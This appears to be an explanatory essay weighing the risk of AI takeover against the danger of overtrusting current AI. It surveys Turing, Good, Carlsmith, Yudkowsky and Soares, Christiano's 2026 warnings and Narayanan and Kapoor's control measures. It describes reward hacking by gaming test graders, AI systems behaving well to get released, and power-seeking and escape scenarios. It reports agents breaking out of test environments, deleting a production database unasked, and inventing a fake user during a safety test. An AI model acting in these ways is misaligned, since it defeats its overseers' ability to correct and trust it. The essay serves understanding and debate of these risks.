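# Is the Fear of AI Takeover Well Founded, and Is Overestimating Today's AI the Greater Danger?

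## Two different fears about AI

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence systems pursuing their own goals gain control of the world, and humans can no longer stop or correct them. Mathematicians were speculating about it by 1951. In 2023, hundreds of AI scientists and other public figures signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Some of the people who build the most capable systems now say those systems could kill everyone.

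Other writers have the opposite worry, that people will hand decisions to machines that are not good enough to make them. The philosopher Daniel Dennett wrote in *The Singularity* (2015), an essay for the website Edge, that the real danger is "clueless machines being ceded authority far beyond their competence".

Both fears concern people losing control over decisions, so the vocabulary overlaps. Loss of control is the broad term for any case in which humans can no longer direct or stop AI systems, whether it happens suddenly or gradually, and whether or not the AI intends it. A takeover is one such case. Overtrust means giving a system more authority, or checking its work less, than its reliability warrants. It rests on capability overestimation, the belief that a system is more capable or reliable than it is.

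### Machines that outgrow control

One of the earliest serious statements of the takeover fear is in Alan Turing's *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme in Manchester. Turing observed that thinking machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by conversing with each other. He concluded that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control", as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*. He spent only a few sentences on this and did not work out how the machines would take control.

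I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Turing as a wartime codebreaker, supplied a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. The resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. This process is now called recursive self-improvement.

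Good's paper was at most partly a warning. He opens by declaring that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He then calls it the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Gizmodo points out that later writers usually leave out both the opening line and this condition. Good also thought the machine would more likely than not arrive in the twentieth century, a forecast Vinge quoted in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). The forecast was wrong, but the argument from self-improvement does not depend on the date.

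Neither Turing nor Good explained why a clever machine would seek control or fail to be docile. In 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a capable system would tend to protect itself, keep its goal from being changed and gather resources, because these help with almost any goal. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, tied Good's intelligence explosion to the risk of catastrophe, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom combined these ideas in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Its title has become the usual word for AI that is much better than the best humans at almost every intellectual task.

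### Machines trusted too far

The fear that people will trust AI too much goes back to ELIZA, a program with almost no intelligence. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built it in the 1960s to hold typed conversations in ordinary English. Its most famous script imitated a psychotherapist who keeps the patient talking. Weizenbaum explained how the program worked in *ELIZA* (1966). It scans a sentence for keywords, picks the highest-ranked one, and matches the sentence against a template attached to that keyword. If the user types "It seems that you hate me", the template picks out "you", "me" and the words between them. A second rule puts the words between them into a stock phrase, and ELIZA prints "What makes you think I hate you". The same rules would work with any other word in place of "hate". When the program finds no keyword, it prints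 a remark without content or returns to something from earlier in the conversation. The largest dictionary tried at that point held about 50 keywords.

Weizenbaum published these details because he believed that once people understand a program's workings, its "magic crumbles away". His own secretary was a counterexample. She had watched him write the program over many months and knew it was a program, yet after typing a few sentences to it she asked him to leave the room. The Eliza Archaeology project's *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024) collects his accounts of the episode, including his 1976 conclusion that very short exposure to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". Researchers now call the tendency to read understanding into a computer's output the ELIZA effect.

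This is weak evidence. It is an anecdote about a woman nobody has identified, and the project found several differing versions of Weizenbaum's famous sample conversation, so he probably tidied it for print. The anecdote also falls short of Dennett's claim, because the secretary confided in ELIZA but gave it no authority over anything. Weizenbaum did see that the first might lead to the second. *How ELIZA’s Success Revealed the Pitfalls of Machine Credibility* quotes his warning that the program shows how easily an illusion of understanding arises, and perhaps also one of judgment that deserves belief.

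Dennett describes how people come to give machines authority through steps that each make "good local sense". People use calculators for long arithmetic and look up timetables on their phones. Satellite navigation keeps better track of a driver's position than the driver does. A doctor who overruled a diagnostic system with a better record than any human would invite a malpractice suit. Dennett doesn't object to any of this in itself, and even says that using the better diagnostician would be a moral obligation. He worries that people may credit the machines with understanding they lack, and so ask too much of them, or that human skills may waste away until nobody can cope when the machines stop.

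Dennett's essay describes artificial agents that "can't think", with IBM's Watson as the leading example, and many people would now dispute that description. But his worry applies to any system given more authority than its competence for the job justifies, including a very capable one if people ask enough of it.

### Why either fear could be right without the other

Dennett offered the danger of trusting AI too much as a reason to stop worrying about takeover, which his essay treats as an urban legend. This does not follow, because the takeover claim is about the goals and powers of future systems, while the overtrust claim is about current systems and the people who use them.

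The fear of AI takeover and Dennett's fear that people will overestimate today's AI could both come true, or only one, or neither. Both would come true if a health service let an error-prone program discharge patients unchecked, and ten years later a far more capable successor, with aims its developers never intended, locked the staff out of the systems they had given it to run. Only the takeover fear would come true if today's users checked every answer and little went wrong, but a laboratory later built a system that outwitted its overseers. Only Dennett's would come true if progress stalled before any system could seize control, but councils went on letting chatbots refuse benefit claims and people lost their homes as a result. Neither would come true if people kept programs to the jobs they do well and later systems accepted correction.

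The two claims are connected in practice. A system with bad goals could use the permissions that people grant when they trust AI too much, and it would be harder to notice if people were in the habit of not checking its work. The two concerns also compete for limited attention, which is why people on each side accuse the other of wasting it. Still, chatbot mistakes don't show that takeover is impossible, and a model that is alarmingly good at hacking may be too unreliable to manage accounts unsupervised.

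### How present systems are made, and how to measure them

The systems at issue are mostly large language models, which are enormous sets of adjustable numbers. In the first stage of training, the model predicts what comes next in passages from a vast body of text, and a program adjusts the numbers to make the correct continuation slightly more probable. In the next stage, the model answers questions or attempts tasks, people or automatic tests score the results, and the program adjusts the numbers again to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Nobody writes the resulting behaviour line by line. 80,000 Hours' *Loss of control*, a long statement of the takeover case by a careers-advice organisation, quotes an expert's description of such systems as "grown more than they are built". People who fear takeover worry that training may therefore instil goals nobody chose. Training matters for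 overtrust too, because a model trained to continue text plausibly can be fluent when it is wrong.

An AI agent is a system, usually built around such a model, that plans and carries out many steps towards a goal with little human direction. A coding agent, for instance, takes a request for a piece of software, makes a plan, edits files, runs tests and tries again when they fail. 80,000 Hours argues that it is enough here for an agent to behave as though it were pursuing an outcome and to adapt when something blocks it, whether or not it has goals in any deep psychological sense.

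Capability is what a system can do at its best on a given kind of task. Reliability is how consistently it does the task correctly under ordinary conditions, and it can lag far behind capability. Suppose a company asks an agent to move its records to a new database, a job of 100 steps, and the agent gets each step right 99 times in 100. If its mistakes are independent and nobody catches them, the chance of a flawless job is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. A demonstration of a flawless job would be good evidence of capability. But a manager who watches it and then dismisses the staff who checked the work has made the mistake Dennett warns about, because nearly two jobs in three will contain an error.

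The same figures have different implications for someone who needs only one success, such as a burglar. Ten independent tries at a job that hard would produce at least one flawless run about 99 per cent of the time. A system can therefore be too unreliable to run a payroll but still capable of breaking into a payroll system. People who fear takeover tend to focus on the best run, while people who fear overtrust focus on the ordinary run, so both groups can describe the same system accurately and still disagree about it.

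The behavior of real AI agents can be used to support both fears. 80,000 Hours mentions an agent that reportedly deleted a company's entire production database without being asked. It also concedes that current models often misjudge what they can do and lose track of their progress, which limits how far they can work alone.

### The quarrel of autumn 2026

By the summer of 2026 the arguments on both sides were old, and few people outside the field followed them. Then OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies behind ChatGPT and Claude, announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. In early September OpenAI's leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, warned about the pace of AI. On 8 September Aidan Clark, the company's vice-president of research, posted that he was wondering for the first time whether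 things were moving too fast, according to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026).

Hours later Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Coxon, 27, had spent about three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and he wrote on X that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He added that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). In one of them he wrote, "Do not underestimate the power of this technology", which reads almost as a reply to Dennett.

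Coxon's argument was narrower than most of the headlines. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate given the pressure of the race, but did not call it fake. He also said that private companies should not be deciding alone whether to build such systems.

Colleagues backed him the same night. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 per cent and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote that more senior employees tended to be more concerned. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, thought it reckless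 not to take such people seriously, but admitted that their warnings were "impossible to validate or appraise". Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, called Hubinger's figure "not unreasonable" on British television. Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for companies and countries to pace AI development together.

Many critics suspected that the warnings were marketing, because calling a product dangerous also makes it sound powerful. Coxon's case does not fit that explanation well. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, though he still held equity in OpenAI. He also said that he had not yet seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but feared what racing would force it to do. This is decent evidence that people in the laboratories mean what they say,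 but much weaker evidence that they are right, because Hubinger's number is a personal estimate and he published no calculation with it.

The public reaction was large, though hard to measure well. In a Blue Rose Research survey dated 9 September, 64 per cent of roughly 2,300 respondents thought it very or somewhat likely that advanced AI would eventually threaten humanity's survival. Franzen (2026) reported the figure in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, but cautioned that the firm is aligned with the Democratic Party and that critics have accused it of using leading questions in its AI polling. Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, while President Trump dismissed the warnings.

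The first rebuttals appeared within two days. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accepted that the insiders were sincere but rejected their scenario. The science writer Philip Ball complained in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026) that journalists had not examined the claims. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour argued that talk of extinction distracts from damage already under way.

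Critics repeated the charge of distraction that Dennett had made eleven years earlier, but they did not always cite the same harms. Ball listed fraud, deepfakes and the violation of artists' copyright, and Franzen was most afraid of people using AI to hurt other people. In most of these cases, AI does what its users ask. Overtrust is a different complaint, and it often got less attention in the September argument. The public dispute continued into October, when the psychologist Steven Pinker gave reasons to think AI might not be so dangerous and Scott Alexander (2026) replied in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*.

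## The case that AI takeover is a serious risk

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, is the most detailed statement of the takeover case. Carlsmith, who then worked at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, split the claim into six premises, estimated a probability for each and multiplied the probabilities. A reader who disagrees with the result can therefore look for the premise that Carlsmith got wrong.

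Carlsmith asked how likely it was that AI systems would permanently disempower humanity by 2070. The systems he had in mind outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. They also make plans using a model of the world good enough to predict the effects of actions such as getting more computing power or stopping people who tried to switch them off. This is a less demanding standard than superintelligence, because a system could meet it by being superb at hacking and mediocre at most other things. Carlsmith also did not assume that there would be an intelligence explosion or that one system would end up ruling the rest.

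### The six premises

The argument's first premise is that building such systems will be possible and affordable by 2070. The human brain probably isn't the limit of what is possible. It has to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts, and its neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while computer chips run at billions of cycles a second. For the date, Carlsmith relied on forecasts, including a model by Ajeya Cotra that extrapolated from machine learning trends and gave better than a 65 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2070. His own estimate was 65 per cent, made when GPT-3 was the leading language model, and many people would now go much higher.

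The second premise, which Carlsmith put at 80 per cent, is that there will be strong incentives to build these agents. He expected companies to build them mainly because running a business or a scientific experiment consists largely of choosing actions by their likely results. Planning might also emerge unintentionally in a system trained enough on another task. His remaining doubt was that much useful work, such as translation, may not need an agent that plans, and collections of specialised programs could do the work without adding up to one.

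Most of the dispute is about the third premise, which concerns alignment. Carlsmith said that aligning a powerful agent may be much harder than building one that looks good enough to release but would seek power in ways nobody intended. He did not say that alignment is impossible.

One reason is that developers can't write down everything they want. They train a system on something they can measure, and the system can earn a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing what they wanted. Researchers call this reward hacking. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI in a boat race that was rewarded for hitting green blocks along the course and learned to drive in circles, hitting the same blocks over and over. People rated another system on how well it grasped an object, and it learned to move its hand so that it only looked as if it was grasping. These cases are easy to fix.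 Carlsmith worried that the problem gets harder as systems improve, because people value them for finding solutions no human would think of, and raters can't mark down a trick they don't understand.

Even if developers scored an AI's behaviour perfectly, training could still give it the wrong goal. Suppose they train an AI to find the exit of a maze, and a green arrow marks the exit in every maze it practises on. Heading for the exit and heading for the arrow earn the same score, so training could produce either goal. If the arrow is later moved, the AI may go straight past the exit. An AI's ability to understand what people wanted would not help much. In Carlsmith's example, an agent trained to collect bananas might understand human wishes very well and act on them whenever that brought it bananas, but its goal would still be bananas.

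Carlsmith still put only 40 per cent on the alignment premise. Developers need a system that behaves well in the situations it actually meets, not in every physically possible one, and they can narrow those situations by limiting what it can do, monitoring it, and training hard against any power-seeking they observe. An agent might behave well in tests because it wanted to be released, but Carlsmith thought this was a fairly specific pattern of behaviour and was unsure how common it would be.

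An AI can be misaligned without seeking power. Carlsmith imagines an AI that runs an electricity grid and, because of a flaw in its objectives, stops supplying one of two towns during certain storms. That would be harmful, but engineers could find and repair the fault. The AI would be far more dangerous if it also hacked into other computers to improve its planning, or resisted attempts to disconnect it. Carlsmith expected capable planners to tend to seek power in such ways because power helps with almost any goal, a claim known as instrumental convergence. His fourth premise is that some released systems will do this and together cause more than a trillion dollars of damage.

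Carlsmith uses a story about chimpanzees to explain why somebody might release such a system. In the story, scientists have engineered chimpanzees to be cleverer than people. The chimpanzees will design vaccines and win elections in return for food and entertainment, but they would take power for themselves if they got a good chance. Somebody would accept that risk in a pandemic, or against a rival who was already using them. Given the earlier premises, Carlsmith put the chance of trillion-dollar damage at 65 per cent. He did not put it higher because he expected smaller failures to give warning first, and because companies have strong reasons to avoid mistakes of that size.

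A trillion dollars in damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, but it is far short of humans losing control. Carlsmith's fifth premise is that the harm would go that far, and he put its probability at 40 per cent. People might respond to early disasters as they responded to nuclear accidents, which led some countries to cut back on nuclear power, and they would have other AI systems to help them. But they might also respond as they have to climate change, which is still getting worse even though scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896. Humans would be just as powerless if many AI systems divided the world among themselves as if one system ruled it, much as chimpanzees are powerless today although no one person rules the Earth.

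The last premise is that losing control in this way would be an existential catastrophe, one that destroys most of the potential value of humanity's future. Carlsmith gave this a probability of 95 per cent. He allowed a small chance that the AI systems would make good use of the world, but he did not expect intelligence alone to lead them to do so, just as a program built to lose at chess would not start trying to win as it became more intelligent.

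### Multiplying the premises

Each of these probabilities is conditional, which means that it assumes the earlier premises are true. Their product is the chance that all six are true together:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

Carlsmith multiplies the probabilities of his premises to get about a 5 per cent chance of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. Multiplying only the first four gives 13.5 per cent, so he was also forecasting roughly a one-in-seven chance that such AI would cause a trillion-dollar disaster by then. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate of existential catastrophe had risen above 10 per cent, but he gave only the new total, so it is not clear which premises he had changed his mind about.

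The product is sensitive to modest changes:

| Change to Carlsmith's figures | Result |
|---|---|
| None | 5.1% |
| First five premises each 10 points lower | 1.8% |
| First five premises each 10 points higher | 12.0% |
| Alignment premise at 80% instead of 40% | 10.3% |
| First two premises certain | 9.9% |

Someone who thinks companies are already building and selling such agents, but otherwise agrees with Carlsmith, would arrive at the bottom row.

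When Carlsmith used low and high estimates for each premise, his total ranged from about 0.1 to 40 per cent. He said his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood. He also felt that the scenario was "a very specific way things could go", and he mostly discussed it with people who were already worried. His 5 per cent is therefore not a measurement, and the calculation is more useful as a test of how confident a sceptic has to be. Somebody who accepted the other five figures would have to put the alignment premise below 1 per cent to bring the total down to 0.1 per cent.

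### Do so many stages make the answer too low?

Yudkowsky calls one way that calculations like this can go wrong the "multiple-stage fallacy". People are reluctant to say that they are 98 or 99 per cent sure of anything. If they give 90 per cent to each of six premises, the product is 53 per cent. If they split the same story into twelve premises and give each 90 per cent, the product falls to 28 per cent, although the facts have not changed.

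It is also hard to imagine properly that the earlier premises have come true. If AI systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, alignment methods would have failed and people would have ignored or mishandled the warnings, so the chance of losing control altogether might look much higher than it does now. A catastrophe could also come by a route that the premises don't cover, for instance if an agent escaped from a laboratory that had never meant to release it. Carlsmith acknowledged all of this. He called the product of his probabilities a lower bound and said he would add perhaps a percentage point or two for the missing routes.

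In a comment on the online post presenting *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he argued against giving up on splitting claims, because leaving a claim whole can hide how many things must all be true for it to hold. As a check, he redid the calculation with three premises instead of six. He gave 65 per cent to the systems being possible, 35 per cent to alignment being much harder than building something attractive but misaligned, and 20 per cent to catastrophe following, which again comes to about 5 per cent. This is a weak check, as he more or less conceded, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises and had tried to keep his numbers consistent.

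A deeper objection is that the list may run in the wrong direction. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the paper considers how humanity might fall into a catastrophe, when it could have considered what it would take to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. If safety requires six separate things to go right, and each has a 90 per cent chance, the chance of safety is 53 per cent and the risk is 47 per cent. Multiplying the probabilities lowers the estimate for whichever outcome requires every step, whether that is catastrophe or safety. Which calculation to use depends on whether powerful AI would be safe unless several things went wrong, or dangerous unless several things went right, and arithmetic can't settle that.

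Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks advanced AI would be dangerous unless several things went right. In his 2021 review of Carlsmith's paper, he estimated an 85 per cent chance that the systems it describes would be possible by 2070, a 95 per cent chance that aligned systems would be harder to build than misaligned ones, and a 95 per cent chance of catastrophe if both were true. Together, these estimates put the chance of catastrophe at about 77 per cent.

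### The claim that everyone would die

Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's founder, later made the case in a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that if any group builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, every human will die.

The argument that AI takeover is a serious risk begins with the fact that companies train AI systems rather than design them. Training selects for behaviour, and many different goals could produce the same behaviour.

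Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence's goals to differ unpredictably from the intended ones, and they use human evolution as an example. Natural selection favoured ancestors who sought out energy-rich food. It produced people who like sweet things and who, once they knew enough chemistry, invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but supplies almost no energy. Nobody could have predicted sucralose from what evolution had selected for. They argue that a superintelligence could endanger people without hating them, because almost any goal would give it a use for the energy and materials people live on, and very few would give it a reason to keep people alive.

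Most engineering can survive mistakes of this kind because engineers learn from them. An aeroplane crashes, investigators find out why, and the next aeroplane is safer. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers can learn this way only from AI that is too weak to take over. In their view, the first system strong enough to take over will be in a situation that none of its predecessors faced, and if its goals are wrong, nobody will be left to investigate. They compare the problem to that of launching a space probe, which its builders can test for years on the ground but can't retrieve once it has left.

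Carlsmith makes most of these points too. He uses evolution to illustrate how training can produce the wrong goals, and he likens a misaligned agent to an engineered virus, which gets harder to contain the longer it spreads. But he treats each step as uncertain and expects people to catch and correct many failures along the way. Yudkowsky and Soares think correction stops working exactly when it matters. They also predict extinction, while Carlsmith's argument requires only a permanent loss of power. The two estimates cover slightly different things. The book is about superintelligence and sets no date, while Carlsmith's figure covers weaker systems and includes the chance that nobody manages to build them by 2070. But even if such systems were certain to be possible and the incentives to build them certain to be strong, his original figure would rise only to about 10 per cent, so most of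 the disagreement remains.

Two steps in the book's argument are much less secure than its account of training. The comparison with evolution overlooks the fact that developers check their systems partway through training and change their methods when they see a bad result, neither of which happened in evolution. Yudkowsky and Soares can fairly answer that developers correct only the faults they can detect, but then the outcome depends on how good detection becomes, which nobody knows. The claim that there is no second try is right if very little of what developers learn from weak systems carries over to strong ones, but if a good deal does, they will have had many tries before the one that counts. The argument is a strong case for serious danger, but it doesn't establish near-certainty.

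### Christiano's warning of November 2026

Paul Christiano is now worried about methods he helped create. While leading alignment work at OpenAI, he helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. He later headed AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. In September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit linked to the company, and he sits on its safety committee. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when he spoke in November, he stressed that he was doing so as a private citizen.

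Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto over three nights that month. Wells (2026) records in *Driverless* that he opened by saying the risk of an AI takeover within three years was high. He meant that AI systems pursuing goals would "call the shots" on Earth as humans do now. He said Donald Trump could no more stop them than a member of the audience could stop the US military. Christiano thought it reasonably likely that many people would die, but he would count a takeover as a disaster even if they did not, because it would end humanity's ability to decide its own future.

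Christiano thinks this could happen so soon because he believes companies are close to automating AI research. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he guessed that full automation could take anywhere from several months to several years. He thought that the six months after it might bring more progress in algorithms than the field had made in nearly a decade, and that the result would be superintelligence. Carlsmith's argument did not require such fast progress, but speed matters greatly to it because he was counting on people having time to notice small failures and respond before the large ones.

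Christiano's account of how the goals go wrong starts from reward hacking. Companies now train agents to get as much reward as they can. Suppose a company trains an agent to repair software, and an automatic grader runs a set of tests on each repair. The agent can pass by fixing the fault or by writing code that recognises the tests and prints the expected answers. Both methods earn the same reward, so training strengthens whichever one the agent finds. When the company notices the trick, it adds a check for it. An honest repair still earns the reward, but so does any trick that the new check misses. After enough rounds, the company could have an agent that is extremely good at judging what its graders can detect. Carlsmith had earlier made the same point about lying, arguing that a developer who penalises lies may teach a system to avoid only the lies that people would detect.

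A person who spots the trick and marks the agent down becomes an obstacle to the agent's goal. Christiano wrote that this kind of training could lead agents to undermine human control, seek power and resources, and cover their tracks. He thought recent incidents had shown that this was more than a theoretical possibility. *‘Sock puppets’* (Field, 2026) reports that in Toronto he described a Claude agent that met human opposition during a safety test and invented a fake user to argue its side.

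An AI agent that cheats on a test does not necessarily want to take over the world. It might have learned only to take shortcuts when they are easy, and might give up when they are not. Christiano's conclusion follows only if training produces agents that pursue reward, or a goal that was correlated with reward during training, across new situations and over long periods. Training must also keep producing such agents as the graders improve. He expects better graders to help. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, an interview for the Dwarkesh Podcast, summarises his view that fixing reward hacks should be enough for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. The hope is that AI systems will work out the rest of the solution themselves during the intelligence explosion.

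Christiano doubts that it would work to keep developing AI for now and stop when things start to look dangerous. He told Patel that the laboratories' security is too weak. If a company built a very powerful system and then held it back for safety reasons, there would be a good chance that somebody would steal the system or the methods behind it. A less careful group could then carry on, and the company would be under pressure to start again. He also doubted that the companies assessed risk well enough to notice when things were going wrong.

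So Christiano wants the companies to stop improving their training algorithms now, before they have anything so dangerous for someone to steal, and to resume once they have fixed their security. That would take months, perhaps a year. Constantin reports that, as evidence of weak security, he said "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into systems at both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to take most of the companies' work on algorithms. Christiano admitted that few people share his view. His argument also depends heavily on when superintelligence arrives. If it is ten years away, the companies can fix their security without pausing this work.

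Christiano's probabilities are quoted more widely than his argument, often without their conditions. In September, he put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 per cent over one year and 15 per cent over three. Those figures allowed for the chance that companies or governments would slow development. In the first Toronto lecture he said that a takeover within three years was "something like a coin flip", but Wells makes clear that this assumed development would continue as fast as possible. Christiano hoped that governments would slow it and that the true risk was lower, though he thought the risk would still be exceptionally high. Because the two estimates rest on different assumptions, they do not show that his three-year estimate rose from 15 to 50 per cent in two months.

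The one-year figures are easier to compare. Christiano told Patel that the risk over the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly more than 10 per cent if developers went full speed ahead without precautions. He seems to have become more worried since September, and Constantin says he pointed to the hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month. But he was describing the rough size of the risk, and his earlier 4 per cent would almost fit the same description. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, remarks that apart from the timing, this is close to what Christiano might have said in 2016. His basic picture of the danger predates the recent evidence, which has mainly changed how soon he expects it.

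Christiano also told Patel that there is about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow. If a takeover would require superintelligence, his estimate of a significantly more than 10 per cent risk at full speed implies at least a three-in-ten chance that superintelligence, if it arrives in that year, leads to a takeover within the same year. Yudkowsky and Soares believe the chance is much higher. Like Carlsmith, Christiano offers his numbers to show how worried he is, and he says he has no model that could produce precise ones.

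## The case that takeover fears are overstated

Carlsmith, Yudkowsky and Christiano all expect AI to become extremely capable, and so do some of the people who think their fears are exaggerated. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor set out the fullest alternative in *AI as Normal Technology*, a long essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, because both transformed society over decades and people decided how to use them.

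Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They offer this as the median outcome and give no probabilities. Someone could therefore agree with them about what will probably happen and still accept Carlsmith's estimate of 5 per cent.

### From invention to everyday use

Narayanan and Kapoor separate four steps that people often lump together as AI progress, each with its own limit on how fast it can happen. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider spread of its use, which sometimes forces firms to reorganise or governments to change the law.

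Researchers slow invention when they crowd around fashionable ideas, as they did when they neglected neural networks for decades. Innovation also slows when mistakes have serious consequences. The program AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any human within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better cars collected better data, but this took more than two decades because developers could not let the cars learn by crashing.

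A product that works in tests may fail in use. Epic, a hospital software company, built a tool to predict sepsis that seemed accurate in the company's own tests. In hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors large numbers of false alarms. The tool had been trained on data that included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its test results partly reflected diagnoses that doctors had already made. Failures like this make institutions careful. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will reoffend, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques.

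Even popular products change work slowly. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI, but they used it for between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of working hours. Electric power did little to raise productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station. Factory owners gained much from it only after they redesigned their factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained people.

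Narayanan and Kapoor think that AI does most of its good and harm when people put it to use. If they are right, a sudden leap in a laboratory would still leave people time to react before any takeover. An organisation would also want to see a system do well at small jobs before trusting it with large ones. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone let it run a factory.

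That works for a clumsy system, but Carlsmith also worried about one that behaves well in order to be released. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception. They regard it as an engineering problem and expect better AI to help people detect it, since developers can examine a system's internals, which it can't hide. How much this helps depends on whether anyone can understand what they find.

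### Is superintelligence a coherent idea?

Narayanan and Kapoor consider superintelligence, as people usually conceive it, incoherent. They argue that nobody can place different species on a single scale of intelligence, and that safety depends on power, the ability to change one's surroundings. Modern humans have much the same brains as their distant ancestors, but can alter the planet's climate because they have accumulated knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as one more tool, so they think the fair comparison is between an AI acting alone and people using AI, and they see no useful sense in which the AI alone would be more intelligent.

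Narayanan and Kapoor admit that chess is an exception, because a human who teams up with a chess program can hardly do better than play whatever move it recommends. They expect few important tasks to turn out like chess. In many other tasks, they think chance limits what anyone can achieve and people are already near the limit. They make two testable predictions: AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events, particularly when the humans work in teams, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

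Recent results cast doubt on the forecasting prediction. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* reports that in a contest on the forecasting site Metaculus, with questions from May to August 2026, a team of ten professional forecasters finished only 0.26 points per question ahead of a team of the ten best bots. That was a statistical tie, whereas the gap in spring 2025 had been 20 points. But if people really are close to the limit of forecasting accuracy, the bots should catch up and then stop improving, so the next few contests will test the prediction better than this one did.

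The dispute about words leads to a practical disagreement over whether people can limit the power of highly capable AI. In the takeover argument, growing capability gives AI systems power, and power leads to loss of control. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that anyone could keep a superintelligence from gaining power, so they think the outcome depends on its goals. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities may rise indefinitely but think people can stop capable systems from acquiring dangerous amounts of power.

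### Control without alignment

Their methods come mostly from engineering and computer security. Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its suppliers. Auditors first run it on last year's invoices and compare its payments with the real ones. The company lets the agent pay existing suppliers but not add new ones, which security engineers call least privilege. A circuit breaker stops all payments if the day's total exceeds a set limit, and if the agent malfunctions, a fail-safe sends the invoices to an employee. The company can reverse any payment within a day. A simpler, more dependable program monitors the agent and reports anything odd. The company can do all this without knowing the agent's goals.

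Narayanan and Kapoor don't want a person to approve every action an AI takes. They expect that person to start approving actions without checking them, or the company to lose business to a rival that skips the approvals. They support alignment training, which has reduced harmful outputs, but they don't want safety to depend on it. They expect more and more human work to consist of specifying what AI should do and supervising it.

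They also expect companies to want this, because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be worth using. Among self-driving car companies, the cautious Waymo pulled ahead, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber sold its self-driving unit. They say regulators can push companies that lag behind, but concede that neither market forces nor regulators worked well for social media, where it is hard to trace a harm back to a product. They also leave out military AI, which is a large omission because armed forces in a conflict may have strong reasons to give AI power before testing it.

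### The AI Futures Project's reply

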